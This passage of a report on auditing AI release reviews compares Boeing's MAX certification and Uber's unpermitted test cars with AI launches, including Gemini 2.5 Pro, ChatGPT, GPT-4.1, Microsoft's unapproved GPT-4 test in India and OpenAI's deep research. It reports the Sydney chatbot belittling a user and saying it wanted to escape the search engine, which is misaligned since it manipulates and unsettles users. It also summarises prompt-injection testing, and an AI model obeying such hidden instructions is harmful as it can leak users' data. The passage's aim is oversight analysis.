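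Congress also loosened one of the deadlines in the 2020 law, which barred the FAA from certifying aircraft after December 2022 unless they had a modern system that helps crews rank simultaneous alerts. When two further MAX models were going to miss that date, Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing add other safety improvements across the MAX fleet. Boeing had asked the FAA in 2013 to excuse the MAX from having such a system, arguing that it would be impractical and expensive, and the FAA had agreed. Boeing made that request in advance, with reasons and on the record, so it was close to a genuine exception, although it had no end date.

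A different kind of gate, a factory inspection, failed before the Alaska Airlines accident of 5 January 2024. A door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. In September 2023, workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair damaged rivets beside it, then closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place. Boeing's procedure required staff to create a removal record whenever they took out such a part, and that record would have prompted an inspection after they put it back. Nobody created the record, so the inspection didn't happen.

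In its final report in 2025, the NTSB attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to provide the training, guidance and oversight that workers needed to follow this procedure consistently. It also faulted the FAA for not making Boeing correct repeated, systemic problems with the procedure. The accident resulted from a production error, so it provides little evidence about whether the 2020 law improved the certification of designs. It is, however, a clear example of an empty trigger, because the inspection might have worked perfectly but depended on a worker first creating a document. Comparing the removal records with the repair log for the rivets could have exposed the gap.

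### What carries over to software companies

The most direct parallel is an outdated safety assessment, such as the bank assistant's report, which covered a build that could not yet move money. A software company can change a product after testing far more easily than Boeing could change an aircraft, so an auditor should check that the version and permissions in the report exactly match those that users received. If the product can now do more without a person's approval, the auditor should also check which earlier conclusions depended on the old limit. Boeing failed to do this when it raised MCAS's limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

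Software companies also rely on people to catch errors. For example, a developer may accept that an AI agent will sometimes attempt a harmful action, because a user has to click "approve" first. The developer should test that safeguard with ordinary, distracted users who see many requests a day. Whoever makes the decision should see the results from the slowest or least attentive users, along with any contract or bonus that depends on the outcome of the review, as Boeing's discount for Southwest did. Labels matter too, since calling a launch a "preview" can have the same effect as calling MCAS an addition to speed trim.

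One difference between aviation and AI is the outside certifier. The FAA could have refused to certify the MAX, and it had initially reserved the two crucial assessments for itself. At OpenAI, the final decision stays inside the company, and California's law does not require a state official to approve a model before release. AI companies therefore lack even the independent check that failed at Boeing. An outside certifier can also be influenced by the company it checks. A separate investigation by Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure when the MAX was being recertified after the crashes.

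The second is the fixed failure rate. Engineers can estimate how often a sensor breaks per flight hour, because sensors have a long service history and their failures are not deliberate. AI models have no agreed equivalent of a flight hour, and people who want to misuse them will keep trying until they find a weakness. A rule such as "one failure in 10 million uses" would therefore give false precision for many of the worst risks.

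Boeing worked to a demanding target, but its calculation was only as reliable as its assumptions. The calculation divided the estimated risk by a thousand and assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing wrote those figures down, so the international team could identify and challenge them years later. OpenAI's standard, that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, gives an outside reviewer no comparable figures. To make such a standard auditable, the company would have to record, before each launch, what it assumes about users, attackers and safeguards, and which result would make it call off the launch.

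## Checking labels: previews, experiments and claimed exemptions

An AI company can affect how closely a product is reviewed by how it names the release, as Boeing did when it presented MCAS as part of an existing function. Safety rules attach duties to terms such as "deployment", "public release" or "frontier model". The people who write the launch announcement usually belong to the team that wants to launch, so if the name determines whether a review is required, that team decides whether the product has to be reviewed.

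Companies can easily use the usual labels to get around their safety gates because the industry has never agreed what the labels mean. A "research preview" may be open to fifty partners under contract or to anyone with an email address. An "experimental" model may be an early version that the company withdraws after two weeks, or its best model.

An auditor can ignore the label and write down four facts about each launch:

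- who could use the product;
- the date from which they could use it;
- what it could do for them;
- what the reviewers had finished examining by that date.

The answers should come from records that renaming doesn't affect, such as access logs, permission settings and the identifier engineers give each build. For the invented bank-software company, the entry for its early trial would be "two banks, from April, can move money between live accounts, nothing reviewed". Writing that entry doesn't require deciding whether the banks were customers or "testing partners".

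### Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model. The launch post, *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025), called it "our most intelligent AI model" and listed its scores on tests of reasoning, mathematics and coding, but contained no information about safety testing. Developers and paying subscribers to the Gemini app could use the model at once. Four days later Google opened it to every user of the app, saying it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap" (Android Authority, *Google is now letting free users try out Gemini 2.5 Pro*, 2025).

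| Date in 2025 | Who could use the model | Safety information available to the public |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Developers and paying subscribers | None |
| 29 March | All users of the Gemini app | None |
| 3 April | The same | Google's statements to journalists that it had run tests |
| 16 April | The same | A short model card, without results for dangerous capabilities |
| 28 April | The same | A longer card that included those results |

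On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that the model had no safety report because it was an "experimental" release, according to TIME. She said Google used such releases to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it before the production launch, when Google would publish a model card. She added that Google had already run safety tests.

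That is a sensible way to develop a product, but by 3 April it no longer described what Google had done with this one. The limited phase had lasted four days, and the app had hundreds of millions of free users. Google published the card 22 days after the launch. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report on Deep Research, a tool it released that February, so a company can publish late without relying on this label.

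*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) describes two earlier promises by Google that bear on the delay. At the White House in 2023, Google pledged to publish reports on major public releases of models more powerful than the existing state of the art. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which companies assess a model's risks before deploying it and explain what part outsiders such as governments play in the assessment. The White House pledge depends on a model's power and whether its release is public, and Google had advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as both powerful and available. A Google spokesperson nevertheless called any suggestion of a broken commitment "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

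Sixty British lawmakers disagreed in an open letter of 29 August, published by the campaign group PauseAI (2025). They wrote that calling a publicly accessible model "experimental" did not release Google from its safety obligations. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they also asked the company to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The company also told TIME that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the March release.

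### What Google had tested before the launch

The lawmakers' complaint combines two possible failures, not telling the public about tests and not carrying them out in time. Google clearly published late. It is harder to establish whether it also tested late, but that matters more, because reporting good tests late does not make users less safe. When the first card appeared, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suggested that Google either had not finished testing or had a new policy of holding back the results until a full release.

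There is fair evidence that Google did some testing before release. On 2 April a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the company had completed "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" beforehand. The development team runs development evaluations while it builds a model, and staff outside that team run assurance evaluations to inform the release decision. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 16 April, also said the evaluations took place "prior to release", and it named an internal council that had seen assurance results and made the release decisions.

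The spokesperson's statement did not cover the third and most serious kind, the dangerous-capability tests under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In the April card, Google listed these tests among the types of evaluation but gave no results, and promised a separate report soon. In the 9 May version, Google said that tests on Gemini 2.0, the previous generation, had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical capability level.

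The framework allows this kind of inference. Google sets "alert thresholds" well below the critical levels. If a model stays under an alert threshold, Google assumes that any model it builds before the next scheduled round of tests will stay under the critical level too. Google could therefore have launched Gemini 2.5 Pro before finishing these tests on it without breaking its own rules. In those tests, the model stayed below every critical level but reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. Google responded with a plan to test more often and speed up its protective measures.

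The cards don't give the date of that result. If it came before 25 March, Google knew about the alert at launch and told nobody outside the company for a month. If it came afterwards, Google released a model to the public whose hacking ability it had estimated from an older one. The second possibility fits the May explanation slightly better, but a dated test log would show which is true.

The model names in the cards are also confusing. The April card is for "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview", but its scores come from "gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25", the experimental model of 25 March. In a footnote to the May version, Google confirmed that the model it had called "Preview" was the one it now called "Experimental (03-25)". A reader of the April card could easily have thought it described a newly released model, when the public had been using the same model for three weeks. The phrase "prior to release"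 is therefore ambiguous, as it could refer to the release under either name. The May version omits the phrase, perhaps only because Google rewrote much of that section.

### ChatGPT as a "low-key research preview"

OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT was much bigger than its label suggested. The company released it on 30 November 2022 as what staff called a "low-key research preview". According to The Atlantic, quoted in Willison (2023), many employees outside the project, "including those in safety functions", did not realise it had launched. Some of those who knew had started a betting pool on the number of users in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT passed a million in five days.

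Helen Toner, a director at the time, said the board had no advance notice either. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said on a podcast in 2024, according to the South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*. Bret Taylor, who chaired the board by then, responded that OpenAI was disappointed that she continued to revisit these issues.

Neither account shows that OpenAI launched ChatGPT untested. Some safety staff may have examined the model without knowing the launch date, and others may never have needed to know it. OpenAI also had reason to consider the launch minor, since ChatGPT ran on a model from its GPT-3.5 series and developers could already pay to use related models. ChatGPT might reasonably have passed a gate that checked only for new capabilities.

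The free web page changed the technology's exposure by putting it in front of people who had never written code. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have foreseen how many people would use it, so calling the label a trick would be unfair. But a preview needs a limit because forecasts can be wrong. If OpenAI had capped sign-ups at 100,000, the most optimistic bet in its office, it would have had to decide within days whether to let more people in, and the safety staff and the board would have had a second chance to take part.

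By Toner's account, OpenAI failed to inform its own directors, which weakens a safety gate more than Google's failure to inform the public. Good test results don't make up for telling the board after a launch, so an auditor should find out when each person who could have stopped the launch first learned of it, and compare that date with the first day of outside access.

### Exemptions that somebody says exist

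A company can also admit that a product is new and then claim that the rule doesn't apply to it. Unlike an exception, a claimed exemption may leave no record, because nobody has to request it.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described one such claim under oath. A video of her deposition was played in court on 6 May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion from a nonprofit. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman, the chief executive, had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, citing the New Yorker.

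In Peters's account of the testimony, Altman told Murati that lawyers had cleared the model to bypass the board. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's did not match. To be safe, she made sure that the model went through the board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) says that Altman's claim was wrong but does not mention the outcome, so a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI skipped the review.

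Murati's testimony is good evidence that the statement was wrong, but weaker evidence that Altman knew it was. He might have misunderstood Kwon's advice, although Murati also testified that he was not always candid with her. She now runs a rival company, which gives her a reason to criticise him, but she also criticised the board for firing him in 2023, saying it had put OpenAI at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

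Musk's lawyers used her testimony to attack Altman's credibility when they cross-examined him a week later (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). OpenAI responded to the suit as a whole, calling it mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor of Musk's own AI company (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*). The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). The case concerned OpenAI's nonprofit mission, so an auditor can't infer from the verdict whether the lawyers had cleared the model.

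A similar dispute concerns features of GPT-4. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, recounts that in the winter of 2022 Altman told OpenAI's board that the joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. It also says that Toner later learned the joint board had approved only one, and that Altman did not tell the directors about a test of GPT-4 that Microsoft had run in India without the joint board's approval. Hagey relied on insiders, some of whom had fallen out with Altman, so the joint board's minutes would be better evidence than recollections.

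In both stories, a chief executive's word took the place of a document that should have existed. Murati discovered the discrepancy because she asked the lawyer herself, but a company can't count on every executive doing that. It could instead keep a register of approvals, with one line for each feature and a date for each decision, that directors can read without going through management. For a claimed exemption, the register should cite the clause that supposedly excludes the product, and the person who interpreted the clause should sign the entry before the launch, so that directors can easily check whether the legal department agreed.

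### GPT-4.1 and Uber's test cars

In April 2025, OpenAI openly claimed a different sort of exemption. It released GPT-4.1 without a safety report on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". Kahn and Nolan reported that OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

The argument has some merit. If a company has thoroughly tested its strongest model and found it acceptable, a weaker one is less likely to be dangerous, and fully reviewing every product would take staff away from the models that most need review. But a model can be weaker on average and still be better at a particular dangerous task, or refuse fewer harmful requests. OpenAI also said that GPT-4.1 was more capable than GPT-4o, whose published safety evaluation had found some risks below OpenAI's limit. Readers of that evaluation could not tell whether GPT-4.1 was still below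 the limit. The public also had no safety report on the stronger model, o3, because it had not yet come out when OpenAI launched GPT-4.1.

An auditor could accept this kind of exemption if the company names the stronger model, shows that it had finished reviewing that model first, and compares the two on each dangerous capability and on how often they refuse harmful requests. Calling a model "not frontier" isn't enough, because the term depends on how the model ranks against competitors' models and the company's own, so a company can make last month's best model "not frontier" by building a better one. California's SB 53 leaves less room for this because it defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

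In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without the permit that California required for testing autonomous vehicles. State law defined autonomous technology by its ability to drive without a person's active control or monitoring. Uber argued that its cars didn't meet this definition because they still needed a trained person behind the wheel, ready to take over. It compared them to cars with advanced driver assistance, which anyone could buy and drive without a testing permit.

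Uber could argue from the literal wording of the definition that it was exempt, but that reading would have exempted nearly all tests from a law about testing. Every company testing such cars at the time put a person behind the wheel, and 20 of them had obtained permits. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles told Uber to stop and, a week after the launch, revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Uber took them to Arizona, then returned to California with a permit the following March. The dispute ended quickly because the regulator could take the cars off the road without first proving that Uber had misread the definition. An AI company's safety panel rarely has similar power over a product manager who reads a rule the way Uber did.

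Uber called the cars "self-driving" when it invited passengers to ride in them. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro its most intelligent model while treating it as an experiment, and OpenAI promoted GPT-4.1 as a clear advance on GPT-4o. Auditors should compare the advertising for a product with the reason given for not reviewing it. The two statements are written for different audiences, often by different people, and an inconsistency between them is one of the few signs of a workaround that outsiders can find without internal records.

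### When a preview label is honest

Previews are useful because outside testers find faults that employees miss, and a small trial limits the harm those faults can do. A company is using the preview label honestly if it can say who has access and what it hopes to learn from them, if something specific will end the preview, and if reviewers approved this version for these users before any of them got access. The public should also be able to read a safety report from the first day of the preview, at least for the company's most capable models.

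OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 Sol meets most of these conditions. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), dated 26 June, announced access for a small group of trusted partners, whose participation OpenAI had shared with the US government. The government had asked for the limited start, and OpenAI said it did not want such requests to become the norm. OpenAI published a system card the same day and described what it wanted to find out, including whether its safeguards would get in the way of legitimate security work. The preview was due to end with a general release "in the coming weeks", which is a plan rather than a test the model had to pass. The announcement doesn't give the date OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group completed its review, so an auditor would need to find that in company records.

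Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview. It published a 244-page system card on 7 April 2026 without making the model generally available, according to *Overview*, an online guide to the card. This preview had more documentation than many full launches.

Google's practice also appears to have improved. It launched Gemini 3 Pro as a preview on 18 November 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as a preview on 19 February 2026, and Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, gives those same dates for the two models' cards. Since the list gives the date of each card's latest update, both cards must have existed by the end of launch day. For most models, though, the date of the latest update doesn't show when the first card was published. Gemini 2.5 Pro launched in March 2025 and got its first card in April, but its entry is now dated 27 June 2025. An auditor therefore needs archived copies to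 check whether a card was on time.

A model that stays experimental may never get a card. The same list has none for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which Google DeepMind says in a footnote it released "as an experimental model only". Under the policy that Doshi described, the card was due at the production launch, which never happened. Google had tested the model, because the May 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro compares the two on dangerous capabilities. The public got some of the results only after 2.5 Pro had replaced it.

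### Wording a trigger that a label can't avoid

The British lawmakers defined deployment as the point at which a model becomes publicly accessible. That definition would have covered Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, as well as ChatGPT. It would not cover a private trial with selected partners, such as the two banks in the invented example.

SB 53 is broader in one respect, because it counts making a model available to any third party as deployment. But it excludes access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Without this exclusion, a company could not send a model to outside safety testers before publishing a report on it. The exclusion also gives companies an incentive to describe an early launch as an evaluation. The number of people with access, and whether they use the model for their own work, would be better evidence of what the access is mainly for than the invitation they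 received.

To close this loophole, a company can write a trigger such as: "No person or system outside the development team may use a new build, or an existing build with new tools or permissions, until the reviewers have approved that build for that group of users. This applies whatever the release is called. Only the reviewers may decide that a change is too small to need approval, and they must record the decision before access begins."

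The first sentence makes the review depend on exposure, and it would have required the bank company to convene its panel for version 4.9 as well as version 5. Because approval covers only a particular group, a test with fifty partners can't become a public launch over a weekend without another decision. Under the last sentence, the people who benefit from an exemption can no longer claim it themselves.

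Engineers change AI products constantly, so a panel that had to study every bug fix under such a rule would soon approve everything without reading it. The reviewers can avoid this by exempting classes of routine change in advance, such as fixes that alter neither the model nor its permissions, and by asking for less evidence when access is small and easy to withdraw. They should check a sample of the exempted changes every few months. If the sample includes a new model or a new power to act, either the exempt class is too broad or someone has described a launch as a bug fix to avoid review.

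## Checking partial rollouts: when a limited test is already a launch

A review trigger based on user exposure applies to the first fifty users as much as to the first fifty million, but product teams often consider a small release part of testing. Most large software companies use staged rollouts, releasing a product to successively larger groups of users. This can strengthen a safety gate, or it can put a product in front of users before the review has begun.

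The invented bank-software company could stage the launch of version 5 properly by giving the first stage a set size, a question to answer, a stopping rule and a decision before the next stage. With the safety panel's approval, it would let 200 account-holders at one bank use the assistant for four weeks, to find out how often the assistant moves money that the customer did not ask it to move. A single wrong transfer of more than 50 dollars would end the trial. In the fifth week, the panel would read the logs and decide whether a second bank could join.

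The company could also switch the assistant on for the same 200 people before the panel has seen any test results. When the panel meets a month later, the product chief can argue for the later stages by reporting that the assistant has run without a complaint. Refusing now would mean taking a working product away from a client, and much of the panel's evidence comes from a launch that needed its approval first.

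### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

In late 2022, Microsoft showed some Bing users in India search results from an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI did not announce until March 2023. The companies' joint Deployment Safety Board had not approved the test.

The test became widely known in June 2024 through Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI. He told Roose (2024) of the New York Times that he had heard Microsoft started the test without the board's approval. He also said that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

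Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, first said that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he said that "after more research" the company had found that Bing "did run a small flight" (an experiment on a share of live users) with an early version of GPT-4. He confirmed that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand and said that the board approved it later. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation from April 2026, dates the confirmation to after that investigation. But the updated 2024 article includes Shaw's second statement, so Microsoft had confirmed the test almost two years earlier.

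The denial did some damage while it stood. On the day of Roose's article, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint and that Microsoft denied it. NZ Herald's version of the article has only the denial. Shaw may have made an honest mistake, since a search engine runs many experiments at once. If so, Microsoft could not readily tell which model had answered which users, and a company that doesn't know this can't control how many users each stage of a rollout reaches. An auditor can check by asking for a list of every experiment that used a particular model, with dates and numbers of users, and timing the answer.

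Accounts differ on what OpenAI's leaders knew. Several draw on Keach Hagey's book about Altman, which Business Today's *Inside Sam Altman’s OpenAI ouster* (2025) and TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025) summarise. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, read Hagey's newspaper account of the same events more harshly.

| Account | OpenAI's part in the test | What OpenAI's directors heard |
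|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, in Roose | The joint safety board found out from reports of odd behaviour and let the rollout continue | Nothing on this point |
| Hagey, in TBPN Digest | Microsoft launched the test without the joint board's sign-off | Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman did not mention it in a six-hour board meeting, and an independent director heard of it in the hallway afterwards |
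| thezvi | Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test | Altman did not tell the directors that the safety board had not approved it |
| The New Yorker, in Madhyamam | OpenAI advised against the test, and its leaders did not learn at the time that Microsoft had gone ahead | Altman did not mention it at the meeting, and the director Tasha McCauley heard of it informally afterwards |

Nobody now disputes that the test began without clearance, and the accounts that cover OpenAI's directors agree that the directors didn't hear of it through official channels. The conflict is over Altman's role. If OpenAI's leaders didn't know about the test, Altman can't have allowed it, and he may have kept quiet at the meeting because he had nothing to report. But somebody close enough to the meeting to talk to a director in the hallway did know. "Allowed" is thezvi's word, and neither summary of Hagey's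 book describes Altman giving permission. A dated message telling him about the test would resolve most of the conflict.

The claim that OpenAI advised against the test is plausible. According to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of building a Bing chatbot on the unreleased GPT-4. That warning concerned Bing in general, so it doesn't show what OpenAI said about the test in India.

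A board that approves a test already under way can no longer protect the people who were in it from the start. That remains true even if, as Microsoft can argue, an earlier review would probably have changed nothing because the flight was small and the board eventually approved it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New Yorker that the breach was "kind of completely ignored". If so, Microsoft's product teams had learned that they could start a test before getting approval.

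The wording of the review trigger also mattered. Microsoft told the UK government in 2023 that GPT-4 had gone through the board's pre-release review. That statement is accurate only if a small test rollout doesn't count as a release.

### What users in India reported

Microsoft also had trouble picking up feedback from the people in its tests. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) describes a post of 23 November 2022 on Microsoft's support forum, in which a user in India complained that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had become rude. She wrote that when she threatened to report it, the bot answered that nobody would listen to her or believe her. Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they resembled those American users received three months later. According to Semafor, another user wrote that the bot should be "removed or fixed completely". The support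 agent who replied on the forum asked whether this was about Bing.

These users may not have been talking to GPT-4. Microsoft said Sydney was a chat feature based on earlier models, and that it had begun testing the feature in India in late 2020. The posts are therefore weak evidence about GPT-4 but good evidence about how Microsoft handled feedback. In February 2023 Mikhail Parakhin, the executive responsible for Bing, wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

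Parakhin's first statement is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's claim that reports of strange behaviour had reached the safety board. Either Kokotajlo's information was wrong, or the reviewers had received warnings that the head of the product did not know about. Participants also need to know they are in a test. Someone who thinks she is using an ordinary search engine will complain to regular customer support, where staff may not recognise her complaint as a test result.

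### Deep research in February 2025

OpenAI staged the release of deep research, a tool that browses the web and writes long reports, in a better order. It opened the tool in early February 2025 to subscribers on Pro, its most expensive individual plan. It published its safety report, the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), about three weeks later, on 25 February, with the wider release. According to the report, OpenAI completed safety tests, evaluations under its Preparedness Framework and governance reviews before the Pro launch, then took time before the wider release for more "human probing and automated testing for select risks".

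On this account, OpenAI reviewed the product before anyone outside the company used it and tested it further before adding users. Microsoft had done neither in India. The Pro subscribers still had to trust OpenAI for three weeks without seeing the results, some of which concerned them directly. For example, OpenAI warned in the card about prompt injection, an attack in which a model mistakes instructions hidden in a web page for its user's. It said the attack might make a model reveal a user's private information, and described the safeguards it had added.

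The extra human probing and automated tests didn't require any customers, so OpenAI could have done them before the Pro launch. It is reasonable to demand more evidence for a larger group, because a fault would harm more people. But OpenAI should be able to explain to an auditor why the first group didn't need those tests, and whether anything it learned from Pro subscribers affected its decision to add them.

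The card is dated February, but the copy on OpenAI's website includes a table of thresholds from the second version of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published in April 2025. Someone must have changed the page after the February date, so an auditor should ask for the file as OpenAI first published it.

### The case for learning from real users

OpenAI calls its general approach iterative deployment. Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety* (2025) explains that the company releases a system, studies how people use it, and refines its safety measures based on what it learns. OpenAI expects AI to advance continuously rather than in one sudden leap, so each release can prepare the company for the next.

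Microsoft executives made a similar argument about Bing. Vice president Yusuf Mehdi told Axios in February 2023 that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab" (quoted in NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*). That month, during a limited preview of the new Bing, Sydney told Roose in a long conversation that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, responded that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

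The preview partly supports Scott's point. Ordinary users held much longer conversations than Microsoft had planned for, and the company found that very long sessions confused the model. It limited the length of conversations within days, before it opened the new Bing to everyone. But a user in India had described similar behaviour on Microsoft's own forum three months earlier, and Microsoft missed the chance to learn from that report.

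NYU Stern's business and human rights centre criticises this kind of testing "in the wild" and would prefer companies to keep products in the laboratory until they are fully tested and safe. But no company can fully test a general-purpose chatbot, because users can ask it anything. The criticism is stronger on who bears the risk, because the company learns from a public test while any harm falls on users who may not know they are taking part.

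A company can stage a release by publishing larger versions of a model over time, rather than by adding users. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way in 2019, beginning with the smallest version and publishing the largest nine months later. Anyone could download each version, and OpenAI could not take it back, so its main control was the wait before releasing the next size. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the company's 2025 post on iterative deployment but said that it rewrote the history of GPT-2 "in a concerning way".

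Iterative deployment is a good reason to keep the first stage small, but not to start it before the review. Reviewers can accept everything its supporters say about the limits of laboratory testing and still ask for the stopping rule before anyone gets access.

### How much a quiet pilot proves

Suppose that a chat assistant makes a serious error, such as recommending a fatal dose of a medicine, once in every million conversations. In a pilot, 10,000 people have 20 conversations each, or 200,000 in total. The chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^200,000, or about 18 per cent, so the pilot will most likely end without one. If the company then releases the assistant to 100 million people who use it equally often, they will have two billion conversations, and the error will occur about 2,000 times.

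A pilot also helps only if the company hears about the error. The last column of this table is for a company that learns of one case in ten.

| People in the pilot | Conversations | Chance that the error occurs at least once | Chance that the company learns of at least one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 18% | 2% |
| 100,000 | 2 million | 86% | 18% |
| 1 million | 20 million | Almost 100% | 86% |

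Even if every occurrence were reported, the company would need about three million conversations, or 150,000 such users, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the error at least once.

A reviewer usually knows that the pilot had no errors but doesn't know the true error rate. Dividing three by the number of error-free trials gives a rough upper limit on that rate, with 95 per cent confidence. For 200,000 conversations without an error, the limit is about one in 67,000. At that rate, the full launch would cause about 30,000 errors. A pilot without incidents is therefore compatible with both a very safe product and a dangerous one.

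The same arithmetic applies to laboratory tests, which are often much smaller. After OpenAI added safeguards to deep research, hidden text failed to make it advertise a website in all 197 attempts, but the true success rate could still have been as high as about 1.5 per cent. With instructions hidden in images, OpenAI recorded no successes in 35 attempts, so the true rate could have been as high as about 8 per cent. OpenAI expected some real attacks to be more advanced than its tests.

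These figures hold only if errors occur at random and later users resemble the first ones, and neither is likely. If an assistant fails only in Hindi, an English-language pilot of any size will miss the fault. Friendly testers rarely try to misuse a product, so testing with them provides almost no information about attackers.

Pilots are much better at finding common faults. An error that occurs once in a thousand conversations would appear about 200 times among the 10,000 people. Staging can also limit the harm from rare errors that the first pilot misses. If the company pauses at 100,000 users, it can expect about two cases of the one-in-a-million error and may catch it before 100 million people have access. This works only if the pause is long enough for reports to arrive and someone reads them.

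### Limited access as a safeguard

In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol went only to selected partners, for a different purpose from an ordinary pilot. Mythos had powerful cybersecurity capabilities. The Information called such restricted releases a "new normal" after a showdown between the Trump administration and Anthropic.

A model that finds security flaws can help people repair software or break into it. If a company chooses who gets the model first, it can give defenders time to act before attackers get the same ability. Limiting access is then a safeguard in itself, useful even if the company learns nothing from the first users.

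Who set a limit affects who can lift it. The US government asked for the limit on GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas The Information presents the limit on Mythos as Anthropic's own decision. If a government asks for a limit, the company may treat the end of the request as permission to launch. Its reviewers should therefore record whether they would have imposed the limit themselves and what evidence would lead them to remove it.

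That evidence can't come mainly from the partners' good conduct, because the company selected them for being trustworthy. Partners can show whether safeguards block legitimate security work. But before widening access, the company needs to know whether the safeguards other than partner selection can withstand people it would never have selected. Outside testers paid to break those safeguards can provide better evidence of this than months of use by partners without incident.

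A release to only a few partners can still reach many people. One partner might give access to five security specialists, while another might give it to 50,000 employees or connect it to software that its own customers use. An auditor should count the people and connected systems that have access, and check whether partners may pass it on.

### What to ask about each stage

An auditor should answer these questions separately for every stage, including any that the company calls a test, a flight or a partner programme.

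| Question | Records that answer it |
|---|---|
| Who could use this build, and from when? | Access logs and experiment settings, matched to the build's identifier |
| Had the reviewers approved this build for this group by then? | The dated approval, compared with the first outside use in the logs |
| What was the stage meant to find out? | A test plan from before the start, with the number of conversations needed to see the fault in question |
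| What result would have stopped it, and who could act on that result? | The written stopping rule, the names of staff on duty, and proof that they have practised switching the product off |
| Where did complaints go? | Support tickets and forum posts, with a sample traced from the user to the reviewers |
| Who decided on the next stage, and what had they read? | Minutes with the results attached, compared with the time at which access widened |
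| Could the company still have said no? | Contracts, launch bookings and promises to customers made before the decision |

The logs are the best place to start. If outside use began before the approval, the company skipped the review for that stage, even if it ran the rest well.

The decision to move from one stage to the next is easier to fake. Many companies use software that automatically raises the share of users with access, for instance from 1 per cent to 10 per cent after two days, unless somebody intervenes. The records will then show a series of stages even if nobody looked at the results. For a product that needs a safety review, the company can reverse the default and keep access at 1 per cent until a named reviewer reads the results and approves the increase.

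## Checking internal use: models at work before any release review

A company that limits public access to 1 per cent until a reviewer approves more reduces the risk to its customers, but its own staff may already have used the model for months, often on more sensitive work than any customer would give it.

Suppose engineers at the invented bank-software company start using version 5 in February to write and test payment code. They give the model a password to the system that moves money so that it can run the tests. The safety panel first hears of version 5 in May, when the product team asks to launch it. The panel can still block the launch, but the model has already had the password for three months without review, and the code it wrote is already in the product.

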